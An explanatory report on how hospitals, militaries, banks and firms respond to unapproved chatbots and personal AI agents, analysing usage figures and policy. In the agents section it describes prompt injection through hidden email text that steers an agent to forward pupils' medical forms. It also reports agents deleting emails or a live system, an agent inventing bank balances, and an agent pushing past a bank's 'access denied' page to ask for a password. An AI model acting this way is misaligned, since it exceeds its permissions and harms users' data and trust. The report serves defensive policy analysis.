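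A note-taking tool can leak patient data even if no one chose to use it for patients. In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting about liver patients at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the summary to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there, according to *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026). The hospital could have prevented this by removing the former doctor from the invitation.

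### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is an AI tool for American health professionals that answers clinical questions using medical journals and guidelines. Doctors sign up individually, and once the company verifies them, they can use it for free without limit. The hospital does not have to buy it, so nobody there has an obvious reason to review it.

Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, surveyed the clinicians who look after inpatients at a large American teaching hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 54 who responded, 36 used AI in their clinical work. Respondents could choose only one platform, and 28 chose OpenEvidence while four chose ChatGPT, so some of the OpenEvidence users may have used ChatGPT too. Most users asked about topics such as rare side effects, possible diagnoses or treatment options, and typically did so less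 than a quarter of the time.

Looking something up in OpenEvidence is close to consulting a textbook, and hospitals don't usually approve every textbook a doctor reads. A general question reveals nothing about a patient, though the answer can be wrong. But OpenEvidence can also write letters asking insurers to approve treatment, and those require details of the patient's case. A hospital would do better to make rules about patient data than to decide whether to ban the whole product.

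### Does supplying a tool reduce unapproved use?

There are few good public figures on the uptake of hospital-supplied chatbots. The Nuffield Trust's figures for GPs are a rough substitute, although they cover all kinds of AI tool. About 17% of GPs used a tool supplied by their practice, and roughly a quarter of those also used one of their own. A much higher share of employees with company AI tools, 88%, told Gartner they also used personal ones, but the two surveys covered different jobs and asked different questions.

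The other GPs were less likely to bring their own tool (about one in eight did), probably because doctors who are keen on AI use any tool they can get.

GPs in deprived areas were less likely than those in affluent areas to use AI, especially tools their practice provided. Doctors under 35 were the most likely to bring their own tools.

The Black Book survey comes closest to measuring a fall in unapproved use. Front-line staff at organisations with "mature" AI governance were 30% less likely to use unapproved AI at least once a week. In a sample of 136, that might be a difference of only about nine people. Those organisations may also differ in other ways, such as having more money or more cautious staff.

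### Does forbidding a useful tool harm patients?

The argument for letting clinicians use their own tools is strongest for messaging. *Improving Communication and Teamwork Between Resident Doctor Teams* reports a small study in which patients with severe heart attacks waited less time for a procedure to reopen a blocked artery when rural emergency doctors used WhatsApp to contact specialist hospitals. Even short delays matter in such cases, and a ban that sent doctors back to pagers would probably cause deaths. But the benefit came from fast communication, which a secure app could also provide if the specialists used it, so the study is an argument against banning WhatsApp without replacing it.

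The case is less certain for chatbots, because most of the evidence is doctors' own opinions. In Blease and colleagues' survey, 71% of users said the tools reduced their workload, and about three-quarters of the AMA's respondents thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients. Neither result shows that patients did better. GPs in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups used the time they saved mainly to rest and cut overtime, which may help patients indirectly. The models have also improved greatly since most of these surveys, so doing without them probably means giving up more than it did then.

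The harms of a ban are also harder to see than those of a tool. The ICO could count the patients' names in a WhatsApp group, but nobody records the diagnoses that doctors miss because they couldn't ask for a second opinion. This is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it doesn't show that bans do more harm, since mistakes from secret chatbot use are just as hard to count.

A hospital can avoid much of the conflict by letting doctors look things up without naming patients and by supplying an approved tool for work that needs patients' details. Supplying the tool takes money and time, but hospitals that only ban unapproved tools leave the need unmet. NHS Lanarkshire had no secure system for sending clinical images, and parents had been sending photographs of their children to staff. After the board told staff not to use WhatsApp for patients' data, the ICO recommended that it consider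 setting up a secure system.

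## How have militaries responded to soldiers' phones, messaging apps and chatbots?

Armies can order soldiers to leave their phones behind and punish those who refuse, which few other employers can do. Even so, military bans on consumer technology seem to work best where someone can check a bag or locker and where soldiers have another way to do what they used their phones for. The US armed forces have moved from banning chatbots to providing an approved platform, which officials say 1.5 million people were using within six months. They have not published figures on how many of those people used consumer chatbots for work before, or still do.

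### Fitness trackers and deployed phones

In November 2017 Strava, whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' movements, built from about a billion activities. In Syria and Afghanistan, where few civilians used the app, bright loops on a dark background showed where foreign soldiers had jogged around their bases. Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed this out in January 2018, and journalists began searching the map for bases that governments had not disclosed.

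A single soldier's recorded run revealed little until Strava combined it with thousands of others. Few soldiers probably thought of a jogging app as a security risk. The Pentagon itself had handed out 2,500 Fitbit trackers in 2013 in a trial meant to improve soldiers' health.

Strava soon limited the map's street-level detail to registered users and left out paths that only a few people had used. This protected soldiers from every country, whereas a military can make rules only for its own.

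In August 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, forbade US personnel to use location features on any device, personal or official, in operational areas. Commanders could make exceptions after weighing the risk. Soldiers could keep their phones and watches if they switched these features off, so officers enforcing the rule would have had to check the settings on every device.

Rules about phones and apps are easy to forget, especially at a home base where nobody feels in danger. In January 2025 *Le Monde* reported that sailors at France's nuclear submarine base had posted their runs on Strava, some under their real names. Gaps between their runs gave clues to when submarines had been at sea.

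In January 2020, just after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division was leaving for the Middle East at short notice. The division's commander told the soldiers to leave behind phones, laptops and anything else that could reveal their location. The Army published no figures on compliance, but this order was far easier to enforce than the 2018 rule because sergeants could search bags before the aircraft left and the soldiers knew that Iran had promised revenge.

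The brigade still had government phones, and *Military Times* reported later that month that brigade leaders had recommended two encrypted apps, Signal and Wickr, for official messages on them. The brigade had banned personal devices but still relied on consumer software, much as NHS Lanarkshire did when it put WhatsApp on work phones.

### Russian phones in Ukraine

Russia has had less success with threats of punishment. After online investigators used soldiers' posts to trace Russian units in Ukraine and Syria, Russia passed a law in 2019 barring troops from carrying smartphones on duty. Soldiers kept using them after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

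On New Year's Day 2023, Ukrainian rockets destroyed a building in the occupied city of Makiivka where newly mobilised Russian soldiers were staying. Russia's defence ministry said that 89 had died and that soldiers had given away their position by using phones against orders. Russian war bloggers doubted this explanation because commanders had put hundreds of men in one building, reportedly with ammunition close by. The phones may have helped the Ukrainians find the target, but blaming the soldiers also helped the officers who had chosen the building.

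In July 2024 Russia's parliament voted to let commanders detain soldiers without a court hearing for carrying personal phones in the war zone. Bloggers close to the army objected at once, because units were using phones and the messaging app Telegram to direct artillery and fly drones. Lawmakers then exempted devices that soldiers used for combat tasks. The exemption made the rule harder to enforce, because a sergeant who sees a soldier with a phone cannot tell whether he is sending coordinates or calling home.

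The Russian ban failed partly because the army had not supplied enough equipment of its own, so many soldiers, unlike those in the 82nd Airborne, needed their personal phones to do their jobs. The Russian soldiers were also at war for months or years, which made it hard to go without calling home.

South Korea loosened its rules instead. Its military had long kept phones away from conscripts, who serve for about a year and a half, but in 2019 it began letting them use their phones in the evenings and at weekends, with an app that disables the camera. It made the change permanent in 2020. This rule suits peacetime barracks better than combat, but soldiers have more reason to accept a daytime ban if they get their phones back in the evening.

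### Signal at the top of the Pentagon

On 15 March 2025, about two hours before US forces struck Houthi fighters in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal on his personal phone to send strike times and the number of aircraft to a group chat of senior officials. The president's national security adviser had accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the chat, and the magazine later published the messages.

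The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that some of the details Hegseth sent matched an email that the commander of US forces in the region had classified as secret the night before. Hegseth had the authority to decide what was classified, and he told investigators that he had sent only details that needed no protection. But department rules forbid personnel to send nonpublic information through an unapproved app or do official business on a personal device, so he broke them whether or not the details were secret.

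Hegseth called the inspector general's report a "total exoneration". FactCheck.org disagreed in *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not 'Total Exoneration' for Hegseth* (2025), quoting the report's conclusion that the messages had created a risk of a failed mission and harm to American pilots.

Federal law required Hegseth and his office to keep the messages, but Signal had automatically deleted some of them, so the investigators had to rely partly on the magazine's transcript.

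A communications specialist accompanies the defence secretary at all times and can reach other senior officials over classified and unclassified systems. The specialist was with Hegseth in the secure room in his house where he followed the strikes. Convenience is therefore a likelier reason for what he did than a shortage of approved tools, since the other officials were already in the chat and a phone is quicker than a secure line. His rank may also have mattered, because few people around a defence secretary can tell him to put his phone away. The inspector general's only recommendation in that report concerned how the regional command marks classified documents.

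Rule-breaking was common at lower ranks as well. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven of the office's reports from 2021 to 2024 and found that staff had not consistently followed the rules on messaging and records. During the pandemic, some used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops because parts of the department were not ready for remote work. The department had not carried out 22 of the 48 recommendations in those reports.

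The inspector general recommended supplying approved tools that meet people's needs, including on mobile devices, and training senior officials to use them properly. The department's information office agreed to both but rejected a proposal to cover the risks of unapproved messaging in annual cyber training. The inspector general also wanted a department-wide study of how many people use unapproved messaging services, but the office responsible offered only a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a future request for data. The Pentagon therefore still does not know how common the practice is.

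### From a pause to competing chatbots

The US Space Force restricted chatbots much as the banks did. In a memo of 29 September 2023, its technology chief, Lisa Costa, barred members from putting government data into web-based generative AI tools without specific approval. Costa cited data security, wrote that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce", and promised new guidance within 30 days, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

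The pause affected about 500 people who had been using Ask Sage, a chatbot service for government work. Nicolas Chaillan, its founder, said it had more than 10,000 other users in the Defense Department, some of whom paid the $30 monthly fee themselves. At the time, the armed services could temporarily authorise Ask Sage only for information they could release to the public.

Chaillan predicted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* that the pause would push people onto their personal devices and create "more shadow IT". He stood to lose customers, and nobody published figures that could test the prediction. But it is plausible, because some online workers and blind programmers used AI even after being told not to.

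The Air Force's research laboratory released the service's own chatbot, NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024 because leaders worried that troops would put sensitive data into unauthorised tools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. More than 80,000 people tried it in three months, and about 700,000 from across the department had used it by the end of 2025.

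The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) allowed users to enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, into NIPRGPT. It barred classified material, export-controlled data, health records and information that identified a person. Users also had to consent to monitoring, which the government could use to investigate misconduct. Monitoring gives the Air Force a record of use, but it also gives people a reason to ask a chatbot at home their embarrassing questions instead.

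In April 2025 the Army blocked from its networks NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force had built to keep people off consumer tools. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that the early chatbots had been good for training, but that he was not comfortable with their security when people were processing personal information and contract data. The Army opened its own workspace in May. U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), which was written with the new tool, names the technology behind it as Ask Sage, a service the Space Force had paused.

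The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT, its generative AI platform, during 2026, but brought the date forward to 31 December 2025 after the Pentagon launched a department-wide replacement. Users had three weeks to move their work. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, they would lose their chat histories, their files would not transfer automatically, and the Air Force gave them no export tool. Deleting chat histories from an official tool gives staff a reason to keep their work in personal accounts.

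### The launch of GenAI.mil

The replacement, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. A message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers, and one senior Army official said people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked them. Hegseth told the whole department to log in and use AI every day. These accounts come from DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), which draws on mostly anonymous interviews with service members and officials.

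Users complained mainly about the lack of instructions. The department had promised free training, but a week later they had received neither training nor a full guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. Several didn't know who could see their questions. An Air Force senior enlisted leader decided not to use the platform until someone explained which tasks it was for. Another official objected that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default. Users could turn this off, but nobody had told them about the setting or why it mattered.

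Others were pleased with GenAI.mil. An infantry corporal who had previously used only commercial chatbots drafted his company's standard procedures with it and said it had covered things he had not considered. He also warned that people had to check everything it wrote.

By early February 2026 every service in the department had made GenAI.mil its main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy made it mandatory, while the Army kept its earlier tools available. The Coast Guard, the only one of the six military branches that had not adopted it as its main platform, belongs to a different department and was developing its own chatbot.

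Training did not keep up with use of the platform. In June, the platform had 1.5 million users, while 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list.

ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, joined Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal on 31 August 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was coming. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both could handle controlled unclassified information. OpenAI had said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the data would stay in the government's environment and that the company would not train its public models on that data.

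### From 80,000 users to 1.5 million

At an event in June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had 1.5 million AI users, up from 80,000 the previous December. He said the earlier number was low because people did not know where to go or what the rules were (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

It is unclear what the 80,000 refers to. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, took it to mean staff using commercial AI tools in December 2025. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* took it as the number on GenAI.mil at launch. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that Michael's deputy James Mazol later said it was the number of people using any generative AI when President Trump's second term began in January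 2025. The same number of people tried NIPRGPT in its first three months.

None of these readings supports a nineteenfold rise in AI use in six months. By December 2025, about 700,000 people in the department had used NIPRGPT. If the 1.5 million are also people who have used GenAI.mil at least once, the number of users roughly doubled. That is still very fast growth for an organisation of at least three million people, but the Pentagon was moving many existing users to a new tool as well as attracting new ones.

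Officials have also counted GenAI.mil's users in different ways since its launch. *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026) gives figures from a department post in May, and *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (Chief Digital and AI Office, 2026) gives the office's own figures from June. Later figures appear in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

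| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million | Users, who had sent over 57 million prompts | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | People who had ever used it | Chief Digital and AI Office |
| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
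| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who had ever used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Michael's claim of daily use cannot be right. The 1.3 million users entered 57 million prompts over more than five months, an average of about 44 each, or roughly two a week. Mazol's estimate of half a million near-daily users is more believable, and would be about one in six of the department's personnel.

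The last two figures also conflict, since the number of people who used the platform in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it. The 1.7 million may have been out of date, because officials had been giving nearly the same number since July. ChatGPT's arrival may then have brought in many new users, but a count that includes anyone who opened the page once would rise in the same way.

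### Did GenAI.mil replace consumer chatbots?

Some personnel, such as the infantry corporal, had already been using commercial chatbots for emails, award citations and performance reviews, so GenAI.mil must have moved some of this work to a safer place. The former Pentagon official Emilia Probasco, quoted in the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, thought the launch had probably improved security because parts of the workforce were "probably" using AI on their home computers. Michael also said that people had been using AI in their private lives. Neither gave a number, and the department has not said how many people still use consumer tools for work.

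GenAI.mil is also harder to access than a personal chatbot account. At launch, it required a military identity card and a connection to the department's unclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a Texas base that publicised the platform. That suits someone with a government computer, but a soldier who wants help with a form in the barracks at night will find ChatGPT on a personal phone easier.

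Officials had planned to add Anthropic's Claude to GenAI.mil, but the company wanted contract terms ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and use in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. Anyone who prefers Claude therefore has no approved way to use it on GenAI.mil.

Money may become another limit. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said the department did not have enough computing capacity and needed to match the size of its models to the task. People used to the best public models may go back to them if their employer gives them something weaker.

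The department can also offer things that consumer chatbots lack. In June it moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. This gives a clerk looking up the current travel rules a stronger reason to use the official platform than an order from the defence secretary would.

The Pentagon could extend the two questions it agreed to ask about unapproved messaging to cover chatbots, at almost no extra cost. If it asked them every year, it could at least see whether unapproved use was falling, though people who fear punishment might not answer honestly.

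South Korea's defence ministry has used a narrower ban. In February 2025 it blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had become popular worldwide the month before, on military work computers with internet access. It also reminded units and soldiers to take care with generative AI. Officials in several South Korean ministries worried about how the company handled users' data. People have less reason to get round a ban on one supplier, because they can use another chatbot for the same task. But the ministry's block did not cover personal phones, which conscripts can now use every evening.

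### Is the work any good?

Michael said that staff could produce a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Rogelberg reports that another official, Jacob Glassman, asked a short-staffed team to write one with GenAI.mil, and the team told him it was their best in five years. The team had an interest in praising its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report. The Next Web points out that the Pentagon has published no error rates or other assessment of the platform's output.

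The Next Web also argues that mistakes in paperwork carry fairly low risk because a human reviewer can catch them, but the reviewer needs time to do so. Whoever signs a report produced in five hours may spend much less time on the sources than a team that had worked on it for weeks. A manager also approved the Victorian child protection report.

Using GenAI.mil for some paperwork can also be risky. Service members asked DefenseScoop whether they should use it for the risk assessments that units complete before a day on the rifle range, or for weather analysis before a drone flight. Michael compared GenAI.mil to a web browser, which people can also misuse and which policies also govern, but unlike a browser, GenAI.mil can write the risk assessment itself.

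The department could test quality without publishing anything secret. It has years of reports to Congress that staff wrote without AI. It could mix a sample of these with recent ones from GenAI.mil, remove the dates, and have experienced staff check the figures and citations without knowing which were which. Reviewers could also record how long each check took, since any time spent finding errors reduces the 195 hours saved.

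## Do personal AI agents call for a different response?

A chatbot can write a unit's risk assessment for the rifle range, but a person still has to submit it, whereas a personal AI agent can do both. Rules for chatbots mostly try to keep confidential information from leaving an institution, while rules for agents must also control what the agents do inside its systems. A personal agent with a work login is therefore more dangerous than a personal chatbot account. But institutions can also control agents in a way they can't control chatbots, because an agent has to connect to their systems before it can do much work there.

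### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Suppose a school secretary uses a chatbot to answer parents' emails. She pastes in a message, reads the draft reply, corrects it and sends it herself. The chatbot receives only what she pasted. If she uses an agent instead, she connects it to her mailbox once. It can then read every message that arrives, reply in her name and open any pupil record her login can open.

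The agent also reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to an attack called prompt injection. An attacker might email the school a line of white text on a white background that tells the agent to find pupils' medical forms and forward them to an outside address. The language model that runs the agent receives the secretary's instructions and the stranger's email as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate them. If it follows the hidden line, it already has the access it needs to find and send the forms. The attacker does not need to steal a password, and the school's records show the secretary as the sender.

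Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, started mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue works on making AI systems do what people intend, so expertise does not guarantee protection against such failures.

Like the early iPhone, and more so than ChatGPT, an agent is of limited use at work until it can reach the company's mail and files. It commonly gets access in one of two ways. It can request a specific permission, such as reading a calendar, which an administrator can refuse or later withdraw. Or it can use the employee's login, either by entering the password or by working in a browser where the employee has already signed in. With that login, it can reach everything the employee can, and the institution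 may not be able to tell the agent from the employee.

### The spread of OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw for free in November 2025, according to Briefly's *Meta and Other Tech Companies Ban OpenClaw Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. The agent manages email and calendars, checks people in for flights and can take control of the user's computer. Because it is open source, anyone can download and run the code, so an employer cannot stop its use by blocking a single supplier's website.

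The first bans came within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. In January 2026 Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts, calling it "unvetted and high-risk". A Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs if they put it on their regular work laptops. Both accounts come from a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* describes a ban by Meta, which is broader than an instruction to one team. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* lists bans at the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun. Both OECD pages are AI-written summaries in the organisation's database of AI incidents.

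The employers had reason to worry. According to the first of those summaries, attackers had used malicious add-ons, known as skills, and flaws in OpenClaw itself to steal login details and infect computers.

In March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that some employees also could not install it on personal phones that used the company's network. Several organisations had to report existing copies for checks and possible removal.

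China banned OpenClaw from government computers but did not try to stop everyone else from using it. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes advice to run only the latest official version, give it the minimum permissions and keep its activity logs switched on. The guidelines also warned that connecting OpenClaw to messaging apps could give it excessive power to read, change and delete files. At the same time, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw apps. The ban and the subsidies can be consistent, because a state bank holds records that a start-up building an app does not.

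Companies soon began selling agents that they presented as safer. By late March, Nvidia had announced NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure, and Anthropic had let users of its own agent, Claude Cowork, start tasks from a phone, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. The AI search company Perplexity offered a version of its agent for businesses. OpenAI, which had hired Steinberger, introduced agents in April that work within permissions set by the customer's organisation (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). An employer that banned OpenClaw in January could buy an alternative within about three months, whereas staff at JPMorgan Chase had waited more than a year for an in-house chatbot after the bank restricted ChatGPT.

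### Did people obey the bans?

There is very little evidence on whether staff comply with these bans. Grad sent his warning on 26 January, before any of his staff had installed the agent, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Valere, a technology company whose clients include Johns Hopkins University, banned it after an employee mentioned it internally on 29 January. These companies acted before staff could form habits, which should make a ban easier to keep, but their accounts don't describe what people did afterwards.

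The Chinese notices asked for reports of existing copies, which could have produced a count, but no figures have appeared. Self-reporting would probably have missed many users anyway. Hardly any of the Victorian child protection staff who had visited ChatGPT replied when their department asked about it, even though it wanted only examples of safe use.

OpenClaw is also a poor guide to how people would respond to a ban on easier products. According to Briefly, setting it up requires basic software engineering skills, so most clerks and teachers were kept from trying it regardless of their employers' rules. The people who could install it were probably better than average at hiding their use of it.

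### Muse and Dots

By June 2026 Meta was developing a consumer version of OpenClaw under the internal name Hatch, according to Sherwood News' *Meta is supercharging its subscription businesses*. In September it launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, book travel and manage a calendar. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported more than 10 million downloads since the launch. Accounts and downloads are different measures, and neither figure shows how many people use Muse for work.

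OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September, at first only for people paying $100 a month or more. An OpenAI executive had described them as "compute-heavy", but the company then found cheaper models to run them on. It opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December and extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The high price kept most people out for only nine weeks, too short for most hospitals or school districts to write a policy.

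Both companies also want people to use these agents at work. Dots connects to the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*), and OpenAI advertises that Dots can debug computer systems (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Meta launched a version of Muse for small businesses on the same day as Dots. It links to Slack, the accounting program QuickBooks and the payments service Stripe, but needs the user's approval to send a message, publish a post or buy something (华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI现场翻车，发布个人AI助手Dots迎战Meta Muse*). A small firm may have no IT department to review how it uses such an agent.

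In internal posts seen by Reuters, Meta employees said Muse had sent them messages about product orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. One employee, who had been chatting about tides and fishing weather, received two bank balances that were not his. A member of Meta's AI team attributed the messages to made-up content, which he traced to built-in prompts meant to keep users engaged between sessions. An invented balance in a chat only alarms the user, but the same mistake by an agent with access to a firm's payments could cost the firm money.

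Another employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted app that she did not recall connecting. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson disputed this and said that users must opt in. Employees also test versions that differ from the public one. But an agent with access to notifications can read the previews of work messages that appear on the phone, even without a work login. NHS England's advice to turn off message previews was a precaution against people looking at a nurse's phone, and it now also protects against software on the phone.

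### Rules on customers' agents

The clearest public rules on Muse come from banks, and they apply to customers instead of staff. JPMorgan announced in October that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, according to *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026). Customers can still share data through "open banking" services, which pass on specified information with their consent. Other American banks are rewriting their terms of service to ban agents after seeing them act without authorisation, according to *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026).

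Royal Bank of Canada told its staff in a memo that it was blocking third-party agents because they might go beyond what customers expected and expose the bank to legal liability (凤凰网, *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令*, 2026). Three other large Canadian banks took the same position (Lagerquist, *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents*, 2026).

These blocks are hard to enforce. *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users' behalf* (Koh and Chee, 2026) describes a test in which journalists in Singapore told Muse to access a customer's OCBC Bank account. Muse first reached an "access denied" page, then kept trying without further instructions until it got to the login page and asked for the user's password. The test does not show that Muse could have moved any money. But a person who sees "access denied" may realise that the bank has a rule, while Muse treated the page as a technical obstacle.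 Stronger barriers also require network upgrades, which may be contributing to a recent surge in outages, according to Ma.

The law is also unsettled. Tan Su Shan, who runs the Singaporean bank DBS, said every bank would have to check whether its terms treat a customer's agent as the customer or as an outsider. A lawyer told Koh and Chee that an agent is not a legal entity, so responsibility for an unwanted purchase could fall on the customer, the AI company or the merchant. Singapore's authorities have urged strict limits on what agents can do on their own and which personal accounts they can use.

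Few employers or school systems have publicly announced rules about Dots or Muse, so their general rules on AI have to cover these agents. The Los Angeles filter on pupils' devices presumably covers Dots, which is part of ChatGPT. But each dot has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A pupil or teacher could set one up at home, and it could keep working without sending anything through a school laptop. To keep it out, the school would have to block the dot from connecting to its mail or records system.

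The rules so far differ mainly in where they apply.

| Who made the rule | What it restricts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Meta executive, for one team | OpenClaw on regular work laptops | Devices |
| Chinese state bodies | OpenClaw on office computers and, for some staff, on phones using the company network | Devices and network |
| Jason Grad's start-up | OpenClaw on company hardware or with work accounts | Devices and accounts |
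| JPMorgan, OCBC and the Canadian banks | Outside agents in customers' accounts | The bank's own systems |

Grad's rule is the most useful model for an employer because, unlike a rule about office laptops alone, it covers a home computer connected to a work account.

### Approved agents can cause harm too

In March 2026 Meta confirmed to Axios that one of its in-house agents had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information they should not have had. Meta found no evidence that anyone had looked at it. A ban on OpenClaw would not have prevented the incident, because the agent was Meta's own. The agent only gave bad advice, as a chatbot can, and a person then made the harmful change. If Meta had required someone to approve the post first, that person might have caught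 the error.

Limiting an agent's permissions protects an institution only if someone sets them correctly. At Amazon's cloud computing division, someone set an agent's permissions wrongly, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report cited by Axios.

The most expensive case so far is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI attributed it to North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a November Futurism report. The tool belonged to Binance itself, the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He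 thought the hijacked tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, the thieves might have found another way in without the tool, given how long they had prepared, so the case doesn't show that AI caused the loss. A rule against personal agents would not have helped, because the company had approved the tool the thieves took over. Approved tools may make better targets, because a company is likely to connect them to more of its valuable systems. When an institution approves a chatbot, it mostly asks where the data will go and whether the supplier is trustworthy. For an agent, it also has to ask what an attacker could do after taking control of it.

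### Treating an agent as an insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Microsoft sells software for managing agents, so it would benefit if companies agreed.

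The idea is useful anyway, because organisations have long experience of limiting the damage a trusted employee can do. A bank may let one clerk enter a large payment but require another to release it. An agent can work under similar rules if it has its own account, access only to what its task requires, and a log that separates its actions from those of the person it works for. A personal agent on an employee's login meets none of these conditions. Its employer can stop it only by cutting off the login, which locks out the employee too.

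Agents differ from employees in ways that call for tighter limits. Fear of being fired or prosecuted restrains most people, and a clerk who receives a strange request to forward medical forms may ask a colleague about it. An agent can act much faster than a person, and the same hidden instruction may work on every copy of it. James Everingham, whose company Guild.ai sells tools for managing agents, told Axios that agents will use all the access they have to reach a goal, whether or not they should.

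### A strict ban or limited permissions?

A strict ban on agents has the great advantage of being easy for staff and managers to understand. It also makes sense while a product is new and people are still discovering its flaws, as they were with OpenClaw in early 2026. The main drawback, as with a chatbot ban, is that some people will keep using the product secretly. Secret use is worse with an agent because the person may give it a password and leave it running for months.

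The alternative is an approved agent that can do only certain things. In the table's example, a hospital booking clerk receives an email containing a hidden instruction.

| What the hospital allows | What the hidden instruction could cause | Cost to the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does anything the clerk can do | It sends out patients' details or cancels appointments | None until something goes wrong |
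| It reads everything but asks before it sends or changes anything | The same, if the clerk approves without reading | Time to check each request |
| It reads one clinic's calendar and drafts letters | A misleading draft | She sends the letters herself |
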